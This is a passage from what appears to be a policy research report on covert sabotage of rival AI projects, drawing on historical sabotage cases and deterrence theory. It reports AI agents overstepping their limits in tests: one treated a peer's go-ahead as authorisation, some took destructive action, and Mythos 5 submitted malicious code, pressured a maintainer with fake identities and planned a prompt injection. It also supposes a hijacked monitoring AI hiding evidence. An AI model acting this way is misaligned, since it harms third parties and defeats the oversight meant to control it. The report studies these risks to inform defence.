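The agents also influenced one another's goals. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. This resembles goal hijacking through an adversarial input, although the agents were cooperating. A hostile agent with access to the message board might have exploited the same trust, but that is an extrapolation. Such an attack would not have worked on every agent, since some refused to take part and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring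 private data.

OpenAI had run the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. In a later evaluation, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. AISI had given AI agents hacking challenges with the developers' safety filters switched off. The agents could also reach the open internet, which surprised the programmer Simon Willison, who had expected AISI to isolate them.

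AISI found 19 actions against real targets, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* attacks. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused harm.

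AISI, quoted by Willison, wrote that it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. It also cautioned that the test conditions don't reflect how the public gets these models, since developers usually release them with their filters on.

In the passage that Willison quotes, AISI also reported that the agent "planned a prompt injection to compromise other coding agents". This appears to be the closest public example of an AI deciding by itself to subvert other AIs. When OpenAI's GPT-Red hijacked the vending-machine agent, people had trained it to do so and chosen the target. But the passage describes only a plan, and Mythos 5 planned to compromise the other agents in order to solve its hacking challenge. It showed no sign of trying to weaken them as rivals or permanently change their goals.

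## What did covert sabotage of earlier technical programmes achieve?

Covert sabotage has probably slowed some technical programmes, but no public case shows that it stopped one. The operation that stayed useful the longest rigged cipher machines so that their makers could read customers' messages while the machines kept working. These older operations are the closest evidence of what a hidden fault can do, because there is no confirmed attack on a rival's AI model to study. They are a biased sample, since an operation becomes public only when someone exposes it or takes credit for it.

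### Faulty goods for Soviet spies

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, gave 4,000 secret documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He evaluated the technology that Soviet spies stole from the West, so the documents showed what the spies had obtained and what they still wanted. France passed them to the United States, where Gus Weiss of the National Security Council staff read them.

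In *Duping the Soviets*, which the CIA published, Weiss describes a plan he proposed to the agency's director, William Casey, in January 1982. The Soviets would get the items on their list, but American engineers would first alter them so that they looked genuine but failed later. By Weiss's account, rigged computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He writes that the Soviets never detected the operation. He had argued beforehand that detection would do no harm, because a suspicious KGB would then reject everything it had stolen, including the genuine items.

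Weiss was defending his own idea, and he gives no figures for the damage. He does report that when the CIA warned its allies, about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were expelled or compromised, and the KGB's technology collection in Europe collapsed. Those losses probably closed much of the channel that had carried the faulty goods.

The most famous story about the operation may be untrue. Thomas Reed, a former colleague of Weiss, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the CIA tampered with Canadian control software that the Soviets planned to steal. He claimed that the software caused an explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982, which he described as "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space" (quoted by the political scientist Jon Lindsay in a 2013 article on the limits of cyber warfare).

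The tampering is plausible, but the explosion remains unproven. In Reed's favour, he worked in the White House at the time, and Weiss also mentions sabotage of a gas pipeline. But Weiss writes of turbines, not software, and mentions no explosion. Lindsay notes that the scholar Thomas Rid found little corroboration for an event that should have had many eyewitnesses. A former KGB officer from the region told *The Moscow Times* in 2004 that poor construction caused a pipeline explosion there in 1982, though he had reasons to deny an American success.

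### Stuxnet's broken centrifuges

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel built to slow Iran's enrichment of uranium. Iran enriched the uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin gas at very high speed. The attack worked in four steps:

1. An insider carried it in. The journalist Kim Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), writes that a Dutch mole secretly installed it in autumn 2007.
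2. It put the centrifuges under strain. An early version closed valves, and a later one changed the speed of the motors.
3. It showed the operators normal readings while this was happening.
4. It limited the damage, so that engineers would blame the machines. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway.

The early version of Stuxnet attacked only a third of the centrifuge groups in a section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could damage many machines without making the operator suspicious.

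The worm stayed hidden for almost three years. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, quotes Iran's president as admitting in November 2010 that enemies had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

### How much time did Iran lose?

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) judged this too many for ordinary breakage and concluded from the timing and scale of the losses that Stuxnet could have been the cause.

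American officials claimed a delay of 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an essay in *Inquiries Journal*. A more cautious 2011 follow-up by Albright's institute, quoted in Iran Times, concluded that the worm delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. Losing centrifuges still mattered, because Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in all. It had installed about 9,000 and lost another 1,000 to routine breakage. Losing a further 1,000 to Stuxnet would have left enough material for 1,000 to 4,000 more machines instead of 2,000 to 5,000.

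Lindsay thinks Stuxnet at best slowed Iran's enrichment temporarily. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and argues that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance, because it exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports her finding that the number of centrifuges rose after the worm's discovery.

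Figures for Iran's uranium stockpile can't establish whether Stuxnet slowed the programme. The Cato Institute notes that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, an average of about 1,490 a year. If Stuxnet had cut output by a tenth for six months, the loss at that average rate would have been about 75 kilograms, less than 1% of the 2013 stockpile. The growth rules out crippling damage but is compatible with a delay of several months. Barzashka's claim of a net benefit to Iran is also hard to test, because nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded its programme without the attack.

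### fast16 and the false simulations

The closest precedent for subverting an AI became public only in April 2026, when the security company SentinelOne reported that malware from 2005, called fast16, tampered with the results of high-precision calculations (The Hacker News, 2026). The report did not establish exactly which programs the malware targeted, but Symantec's *Fast16* soon identified them as two commercial programs for simulating physical events. The malware corrupted them only when engineers used them to model the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

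According to Zetter, the malware was meant to make sound designs look like failures. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated the simulation on a different machine would get the same wrong answer. David Albright told Zetter that the target was probably Iran, though he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. Zetter reports evidence that the United States, Israel or an ally created the malware.

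Symantec has confirmed what the code was built to do, but not what it achieved. Albright thinks it could have been "very disruptive", wasting time and lowering morale. Symantec writes that nobody knows how the engineers reacted, and that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the results. One clue that they did notice is that the attackers added support for an older version of the software after a newer one, which suggests that the engineers suspected the software and went back to an earlier release. If so, the attackers learned of the switch and adapted their code to it.

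The malware sat unnoticed on a public file-checking site from 2017 until a SentinelOne researcher found it in 2019. He tried for years to work out its purpose and succeeded only with the help of AI.

### Cipher machines, random numbers and bomb plans

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had it sell machines whose codes they could break. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in 2020. The *Post* reported that in the 1980s the company's machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers read. Some customers grew suspicious long before 2020. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War of 1982 but kept buying them after a company representative blamed a different device. The Soviet Union and China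 never became customers.

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating random numbers for encryption, which the American standards agency NIST approved in 2006. It used two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a changing secret number s:

- output = the x-coordinate of s × Q
- next secret number = the x-coordinate of s × P

Someone who had chosen the points so that P = d × Q, and kept d, could predict every later output, while nobody else could feasibly work out d. Multiplying the point behind an output by d would give the next secret number, because d × (s × Q) = s × P. The standard withheld a few digits of each output, but a computer could quickly try every possibility.

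Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007 but could not show that anyone held d. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that leaked documents appeared to confirm that the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor in the standard, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. By then intruders had secretly replaced Q in firewalls made by Juniper Networks, which let them exploit the weakness themselves.

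Operation Merlin resembled Farewell on a smaller scale. In 2000 the CIA had a Russian engineer deliver deliberately flawed plans for a nuclear weapon component to an Iranian office in Vienna. The journalist James Risen revealed the operation in *State of War* (2006). He wrote that the engineer had spotted a flaw and hinted at it in a covering letter, and that Iran might have learned from the correct parts. Government witnesses disputed his account at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking information about the operation. No public evidence shows whether Iran used the plans.

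| Case | Access | Time hidden | Damage | How it came out | Victim's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farewell | A defector's list of what Soviet spies wanted | Never detected, by Weiss's account | Faulty equipment, amount unknown | American accounts | None known |
| Stuxnet | An insider at the plant | Almost 3 years | About 1,000 centrifuges, probably | It spread too far | Replaced machines and expanded |
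| fast16 | Unknown, with continuing intelligence | About 20 years from the public | Unknown | A leak, then analysis with AI | Perhaps changed software versions |
| Crypto AG | Ownership of the supplier | About 50 years, despite suspicions | Decades of readable messages | Leaked agency histories | Some suspected, many kept buying |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Influence over a standard | About a year before experts saw the risk | Unknown | Mathematical analysis, then leaks | NIST withdrew it after seven more years |
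| Merlin | A Russian engineer as courier | About 6 years | None shown | A journalist's book | None known |

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer offers an explanation for why such operations often disappoint. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021), he argues that an attacker who works by secretly exploiting someone else's system faces a trade-off between three things:

- **Speed** is the time from starting the operation to producing an effect.
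- **Intensity** combines how severe the effect is with how many targets it reaches.
- **Control** is the attacker's command over the system and over what happens as a result.

Improving an attack's speed, breadth or control tends to worsen the other two. A hurried attacker learns less about the target and makes more mistakes. A wider attack gives more people the chance to notice it. Careful control requires long study of the system and usually a narrower attack. Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximise at most two of the three.

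He tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. An attack on the power grid in 2015 took 19 months to carry out, and its effects lasted less than 6 hours. A more ambitious attempt in 2016 took 31 months, and the Ukrainians reversed it within 75 minutes. NotPetya, in 2017, took only 6 months and reached far more computers, but it also caused collateral damage the attackers had not intended.

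Stuxnet fits the pattern, though less closely than Maschmeyer suggests. He writes that it took five years to develop, but Zetter reports that the attackers were preparing it in 2005 and had it inside Natanz by 2007. The five years must therefore include improvements to a weapon already in use.

His claim that discovery typically means failure is harder to accept. He reasons that a victim can delete a virus and fix the weakness it exploited. But Zetter reports that Stuxnet went on harming Iran's programme after its discovery, because engineers began to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. Weiss had counted on the same reaction from the KGB.

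*The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) adds that such operations become less useful as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. The trilemma therefore least constrains an attacker who can wait and only wants to slow a rival's progress, as was apparently the case with fast16.

### What carries over to AI

Applying this record to AI is an extrapolation. Every operation in the table relied on a well-placed person, a trusted supplier or detailed knowledge of the target, and an attacker who wants a precise effect on an AI would probably need similar access. Planting poisoned text on the public web requires none of these, but gives the attacker much less control over the result. The Farewell case closely resembles a company training its model on a rival's answers, because the victim collects the faulty material itself and may not understand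 it well enough to check it.

The victims of Stuxnet and fast16 had a major advantage over an AI developer because they could check whether their systems' outputs were correct. Engineers at Natanz knew how fast a centrifuge should spin and, if they had suspected tampering, could have measured its speed with an instrument the worm did not control. The weapons designers could likewise have repeated a simulation on a computer outside the network. Nobody can specify in advance how a good AI research assistant should respond to every problem, so its developer often has no correct response to compare with the assistant's. False readings lasted almost three years in a plant where every motor had a specified speed, so a slight loss of judgement in an AI could plausibly last longer.

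The lack of a specification also makes the attacker's job harder. Stuxnet's makers tested their sabotage in the United States before using it, and fast16's makers knew which numbers to change. Someone who poisons a model's training data can't calculate the result in the same way, and testing the attack on a different model may give misleading results. Because narrow training has unpredictable effects, control will probably be the hardest of Maschmeyer's three to achieve, at least for an attacker who wants to change a rival's goals rather than just weaken it.

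Sabotage may be easier to scale against an AI model than it was against Iran's centrifuges. Stuxnet had to infect more computers to do more damage, and its spread led to its discovery. A developer runs thousands of copies of one model, so a single change to the weights affects all of them without another break-in, although more users also have a chance to notice it. Repair could be easier too. Iran had to build new centrifuges from limited materials, whereas an AI company can easily copy clean weights if it still has them and knows which they are.

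Of the effects of earlier sabotage, distrust may carry over best to AI. Large models make unexplained mistakes every day, and an owner who learned of one successful attack would struggle to rule out sabotage as the cause of the next one. But suspicion doesn't always change what a victim does. Argentina had good reason to doubt its cipher machines but kept using them after the supplier gave a plausible explanation.

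## Can deterrence work against an attack that cannot be detected or traced?

Threats of punishment do little to deter an attack that the victim will probably miss or fail to trace. Defences that make the attack likely to fail can deter it whoever the attacker is, but they won't stop attempts that require almost no resources. Some strategists would use sabotage as a deterrent against a rival's most dangerous AI projects. Sabotage that the rival mistakes for bad luck can delay such a project, but it gives the rival no reason to abandon it.

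### When punishment deters

Deterrence by punishment is a threat to make the attacker suffer afterwards. For an attacker that weighs gains against costs, it works if

gain < P(detected) × P(attributed) × P(punished) × loss

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and punishment would cost it 100. The victim has a 30% chance of detecting the attack, a 40% chance of then tracing it, and a 70% chance of then punishing the attacker. The expected penalty is

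0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 = 8.4

so the attack pays, although the punishment is ten times as large as the gain.

The victim could threaten a heavier punishment, but that would probably make punishment less likely, because severe retaliation would also harm or endanger the victim, and the attacker knows this. In this example, a loss of 120 would be enough to deter the attack if the probabilities stayed the same. But if doubling the loss to 200 halved the chance of punishment, the expected penalty would still be 8.4.

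Retaliating in kind has a different weakness, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state losing the race to advanced AI might gladly accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for damage to the leader's, as a chess player gives up a rook for a queen.

An attacker that hijacks its victim can lower all three probabilities. If the AI that monitors a company's training runs secretly serves a rival, it can ignore the evidence, blame someone else or advise against responding. Cutting the chance of punishment from 70% to 10% would reduce the expected penalty from 8.4 to 1.2. An AI that decides for itself whether to retaliate would have no reason to if the attack had given it the attacker's goals. This is an extrapolation from theories about states, whose leaders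 still want to punish an attacker who has tampered with their computers.

### Sabotage or a bad run?

Before punishing anyone, a victim has to decide whether an attack happened at all. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is sabotaging a given training run. A sabotaged run disappoints 80% of the time, and a clean run 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such runs, saboteurs hit 50, of which 40 disappoint. Of the 950 clean runs, 190 disappoint. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a disappointing run involved sabotage:

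(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

The poor result more than triples the company's estimate of the probability that it was attacked. But if the company retaliated after every disappointing run, it would about five times in six be responding to an attack that never happened.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence. If an attacker sabotages every run and innocent failures are independent of one another, two poor runs in a row raise the probability of sabotage to 46%, and three raise it to 77%. But innocent failures are often not independent, because the same software bug or poor data can spoil several runs in a row.

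More specific evidence would raise the probability of sabotage faster. If the company found a sign of tampering that appears in 80% of sabotaged runs but only 1% of clean ones, the probability would jump from 5% to 81%. The company would still have to work out who was responsible. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, expects the same uncertainty in AI-assisted cyberwar, where a state whose system fails won't know whether to blame an enemy or its own mistake.

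### How better detection can weaken deterrence

It seems obvious that better detection should strengthen deterrence, but Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, proved that it sometimes does the opposite. They studied a defender who faces several possible attackers and can make three kinds of mistake:

- A false alarm is a perceived attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database. Hackers working for the party's Michigan branch had been running a test.
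- A detection failure is an attack that the defender misses, as Iran missed Stuxnet.
- Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 American investigators at first blamed Iraq for break-ins to military networks that turned out to be the work of three teenagers in California and Israel.

In their model, at most one attacker gets an opportunity, and attacking is worth x to it. The defender then sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate. Retaliation costs its target 1. It brings the defender a benefit of y if the target is guilty, but y − 1, which is a loss, if the target is innocent. Two rules follow:

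- The defender retaliates against a suspect if P(guilty) > 1 − y.
- The attacker attacks if x > P(retaliation if it attacks) − P(retaliation if nobody attacks).

The simple condition for deterrence leaves out the subtraction in the second rule. A state has less to lose by attacking if false alarms would bring retaliation on it even when it does not attack.

When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it also unintentionally encourages the others, because the defender suspects it more and them less, so they can attack at lower risk. American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers gain most by imitating an aggressive state whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify.

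| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Strengthens it |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprit is clear | Strengthens it |
| Detecting more attacks in general, with culprits as easy to identify as before | Strengthens it |
| Missing some attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party | Strengthens it |
| Detecting more attacks that look like someone else's work | Can weaken it |
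| Finding proof of some attacks, when weaker evidence was already enough to retaliate | Can weaken it |

The fifth row is the most relevant to AI. In an invented example, Iran has two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks and recognises the rest as probably Israeli. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. The effects spread in three steps:

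1. Evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is no longer reliable, so Iran stops acting on it.
2. Saudi Arabia, now safe from retaliation, attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli.
3. Evidence that points to Israel becomes unreliable too, so Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

The last row of the table works differently, as another example shows. The United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then discover code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. An alarm without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates after only a third of such alarms. It always retaliates when analysts find the code, but they find it too rarely to offset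 this drop, so North Korea's rate of attack rises from a quarter to a third.

These results assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. They also come from a model of cyberattacks between states, so applying them to tools for inspecting AI models is an extrapolation. A hash can show that someone changed a model's weights, but not who did it. If the owner would never retaliate on that evidence alone, the hash makes punishment no more likely, though it does help the owner repair the model. A secret loyalty may point to the attacker more clearly, because it benefits someone in particular, but an attacker who only wanted to discredit a rival's model could plant a loyalty to a third country, ideally one that the victim already distrusts.

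Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender deters attacks better if it commits in advance to a policy of retaliation, because it tends to be too lenient once an attack is over. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they recommend retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. The origin of hidden changes to AI models may rarely be clear, so this policy would often mean not retaliating.

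### Sabotage as the threat

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*, turns sabotage into the deterrent. It is meant to discourage any state from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reconstruct the argument for a case in which the United States is ahead:

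1. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. China would rather risk war than let the United States do that.
3. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China.
4. Both countries therefore hold back.

The attacks ranked earlier, from spying to physical strikes, form an escalation ladder, and covert degradation of training runs is one of the lower rungs. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. Covert sabotage can pass for an ordinary bad run, which gives the saboteur some protection from retaliation but also means the rival may never realise it has been warned.

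Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable. The victim can see it coming, knows who ordered it, and would have enough weapons left to strike back. AI, by contrast, advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A state might hide its project, and an attacker could use AI to disguise an attack by imitating another country's coding style. They also doubt that states would carry out the threat, since the target might retaliate. In 2018, for instance, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The risk of retaliation is a weaker objection to covert attacks than to open ones, because a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has less to fear.

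Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at the policy institute RAND, raised further objections in 2025. Mazarr summarises several in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of sites that matter to the other's AI industry without using nuclear weapons. Neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Each would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

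The RAND group also argued that a state has little reason to give in, because it loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having a rival destroy it. It may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. This argument would be very strong if the state had to give up AI altogether. But Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. A state could avoid that and keep the rest of its AI programme, so it might lose much less by giving in than by being attacked. However, it would need to know which activity would provoke the attack, and it can't learn that from an unexplained failure in training.

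*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), focuses on whether sabotage would work. It argues that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice interference and return to an earlier copy, and the sabotage would only delay them. In two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample. MIRI may also be too confident that developers would notice, since a small loss of capability can look like ordinary variation between test scores. But this doesn't make the threat an effective deterrent, because sabotage mild enough to escape notice would probably also only delay the project.

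MIRI argues that if sabotage can only cause delay, the threat of it is too weak to deter a state that expects superintelligence to bring it global dominance. The state's rival would have to threaten punishment outside the AI sector, with a greater risk of war. MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the chips and data centres that advanced AI requires.

### Does preemption make attribution unnecessary?

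Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics have wrongly judged MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM instead threatens to disable a dangerous project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could not identify the saboteur.

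The logic is sound as far as it goes. Let q be the chance that sabotage ruins the project. Then a bid for superintelligence pays if

(1 − q) × gain > cost of the bid

and the probability of attribution doesn't appear. If success is worth 100 and the bid costs 20, the state should give up once it believes q is above 80%.

However, q is the rival's own estimate of the chance of sabotage, and covert sabotage does little to raise it. In the earlier example, a company with one disappointing run would put the chance of sabotage at 17%. It would probably fix whatever it thought had gone wrong and try again.

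Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if other communication fails, a rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. A rival that blames its own engineers for the damage would not learn this. Even one that suspects sabotage has to guess what provoked it and whom to negotiate with. The saboteur could explain privately, but it would lose most of its deniability. So attribution matters when a state uses a particular act of sabotage to communicate, even if it may not matter for the threat of sabotage in general.

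They have better answers on some other points. They note that the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, so deterrence doesn't always need a precise red line. They also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. Both benefits still depend on the state taking the threat seriously.

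### A weapon that has to stay secret

A capability can't deter rivals who don't know about it. If its owner claims to have it, rivals may not believe the claim, and if the owner demonstrates it, rivals can learn to counter it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares this problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but hasn't told anyone about it. States have faced the same problem with other secret weapons. During the 1960s, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines and kept quiet about it. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to regain part of their advantage.

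Green and Long suggest hiding a capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter, and revealing one that has substitutes and that the rival will be slow to counter. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), concludes that states are more likely to signal a secret capability in the second case.

Extrapolated to AI, this advice applies differently to particular operations and general abilities. A backdoor already inside a rival's model is hard to replace, since planting it may have taken an insider and many months. It could also be easy to remove if the rival learned of it and still had a clean copy of the model. The attacker should therefore keep it secret, which means it can't deter anyone. A general ability to poison public text is easier to reveal, because several states probably have it and defenders can't quickly fix the whole web. But published experiments have already shown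 that such poisoning is possible, so announcing the ability would do little to make rivals more afraid.

A state might instead reveal the effect of a weapon and hide how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false details about it. Holmes (2020) makes the same suggestion in *Article Review 145*, a response to their later article, and adds that a weapon too secret to practise with may fail when its owner needs it.

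A saboteur could make a rival believe its threat by ruining one of the rival's training runs and proving it had done so, for example by predicting the exact fault. But the rival would then know that someone had got in, and would investigate its data, staff and software until it found out how. The saboteur would therefore probably lose its access after each demonstration. To make the threat convincing again, it would need another way in, and the rival would have to believe it had one.

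Covert sabotage is therefore a poor first step in an escalation meant to warn the rival before anything worse happens. It better suits a state that has given up on changing its rival's mind and only wants more time.

### Making attacks fail

The main alternative to punishment is deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that the attack will probably fail. Mueller's chapter treats denial, punishment and reassurance as three ways to prevent attacks on AI development. He thinks that threats of retaliation will do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, but that defences work the same way whoever the attacker is.

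He also suggests that attacks subtle enough to stay hidden may have smaller effects, which would reduce both the attacker's gain and its risk. That is plausible for a single attack, but small losses from repeated attacks can add up, as in the earlier example of the rival whose research grew slightly more slowly.

Denial works if

P(success) × gain < cost of an attempt

and Mueller stresses the right-hand side. If an attempt costs almost nothing, an attacker has little reason not to try, however poor the odds. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 1, defences deter the attack once its chance of success falls below 10%. With a cost of 0.01, they have to push the chance below 0.1%.

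Denial should therefore deter some kinds of subversion better than others. Posting poisoned text on public websites takes little effort, so attackers may keep doing it even if filters block most of it. Placing an insider in a rival company takes time and puts a valuable agent at risk, so even moderately good security could persuade an attacker not to try. An attacker who wants a precise effect, such as a secret loyalty, will probably need this harder kind of access, which helps defenders.

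Resilience can deter in the same way, by reducing the attacker's gain. If a company keeps clean copies of its models and tamper-proof records of its training data, an attack may delay it by weeks rather than the year the attacker had hoped for. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making resilience the basis of American policy, and Mazarr proposes a similar strategy combined with promises not to attack. But the defender has to pay for these measures in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected.

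Better attribution would help to deter attackers who get past these defences. But the results of Baliga and colleagues suggest that Mueller goes slightly too far in calling the ability to trace attacks "unequivocally desirable", because detecting more attacks without being able to tell the culprits apart can make every attacker bolder. Investigators would do better to improve detection and attribution together, for example by recording who supplied each batch of training data as well as checking it for poison.

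Denial also conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, since rivals can't threaten a project they are unable to sabotage. But many protections against MAIM's lower rungs, such as vetting staff and guarding training data, also protect against criminals, terrorists and disloyal employees, so a state that went without them would be exposed to those attackers too. Visibility into each other's projects would also matter, since a rival that can't tell what a heavily guarded project is for may assume the worst.

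## Does secret subversion make striking first more attractive?

Secret subversion makes striking first more attractive when the attacker expects both to succeed and to stay hidden. Fear of being attacked is usually a weaker reason to strike first, because corrupting a rival's AI does little to stop the rival from doing the same. Fear matters more if the attack can take over the systems the rival would use to respond, or if the attacker has a backdoor it must use soon or lose. Nobody has tested this on rival AI systems, so the argument extrapolates from theories about states.

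### Where subversion fits in the security dilemma

Jervis combined his two questions, whether attack has the advantage and whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones, into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous, because peaceful states have to act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but all states may still be able to feel safe |
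| Preparations look different | Aggression is possible, but states get a warning | Doubly stable |

He thought Europe before 1914 came close to the first world, and that most periods of history resembled the one to its right.

Crude attacks, such as posting poisoned text, probably take fewer resources to carry out than to defend against, but precisely changing a rival's goals takes much more than a crude attack does.

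In a crisis, the incentive to strike first depends largely on whether doing so is better than absorbing an attack and retaliating. A missile that hits a silo destroys a weapon that the victim could have fired back. Most subversion offers no such advantage, because poisoning a rival's training data doesn't stop the rival's hackers and insiders from poisoning the attacker's data in return. Hijacking the AI that a rival uses to detect attacks or direct its response would be different, because it could prevent the rival from retaliating.

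A backdoor may also create pressure to act early. Jervis observed that states must use highly vulnerable weapons before an enemy can attack them. A backdoor in a rival's model is similarly vulnerable, because the attacker loses it if the rival replaces the model or restores an older copy. The rival is most likely to do that in a crisis, when it starts checking everything, so the attacker has a reason to use the backdoor before then.

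On the second question, Jervis argued that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A backdoor in someone else's model fits this description, since it does nothing to protect one's own. But the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons helps peaceful states only if they can see what others are preparing. An offensive army usually takes a long time to build and is hard to disguise, so neighbouring states get a warning. Outsiders can see little of the preparation for subverting a model, and much of the research, like OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, is also research on defence. So in practice subversion belongs in the top row of the table, and its danger depends on whether defenders can gain the advantage.

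That also makes it hard for a peaceful state to prove its intentions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage. Beliefs about which has the advantage also matter, even when they are wrong. Van Evera considers the question of how to control false beliefs that attack is easy urgent, but says it is hard to answer because the origins of these beliefs are obscure.

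### A game for two players

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between holding back and secretly attacking the other's AI. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them. An attacker gets caught with probability c, which lowers its payoff by 3 if the victim was holding back.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A attacks | 4 − 3c | 1 |

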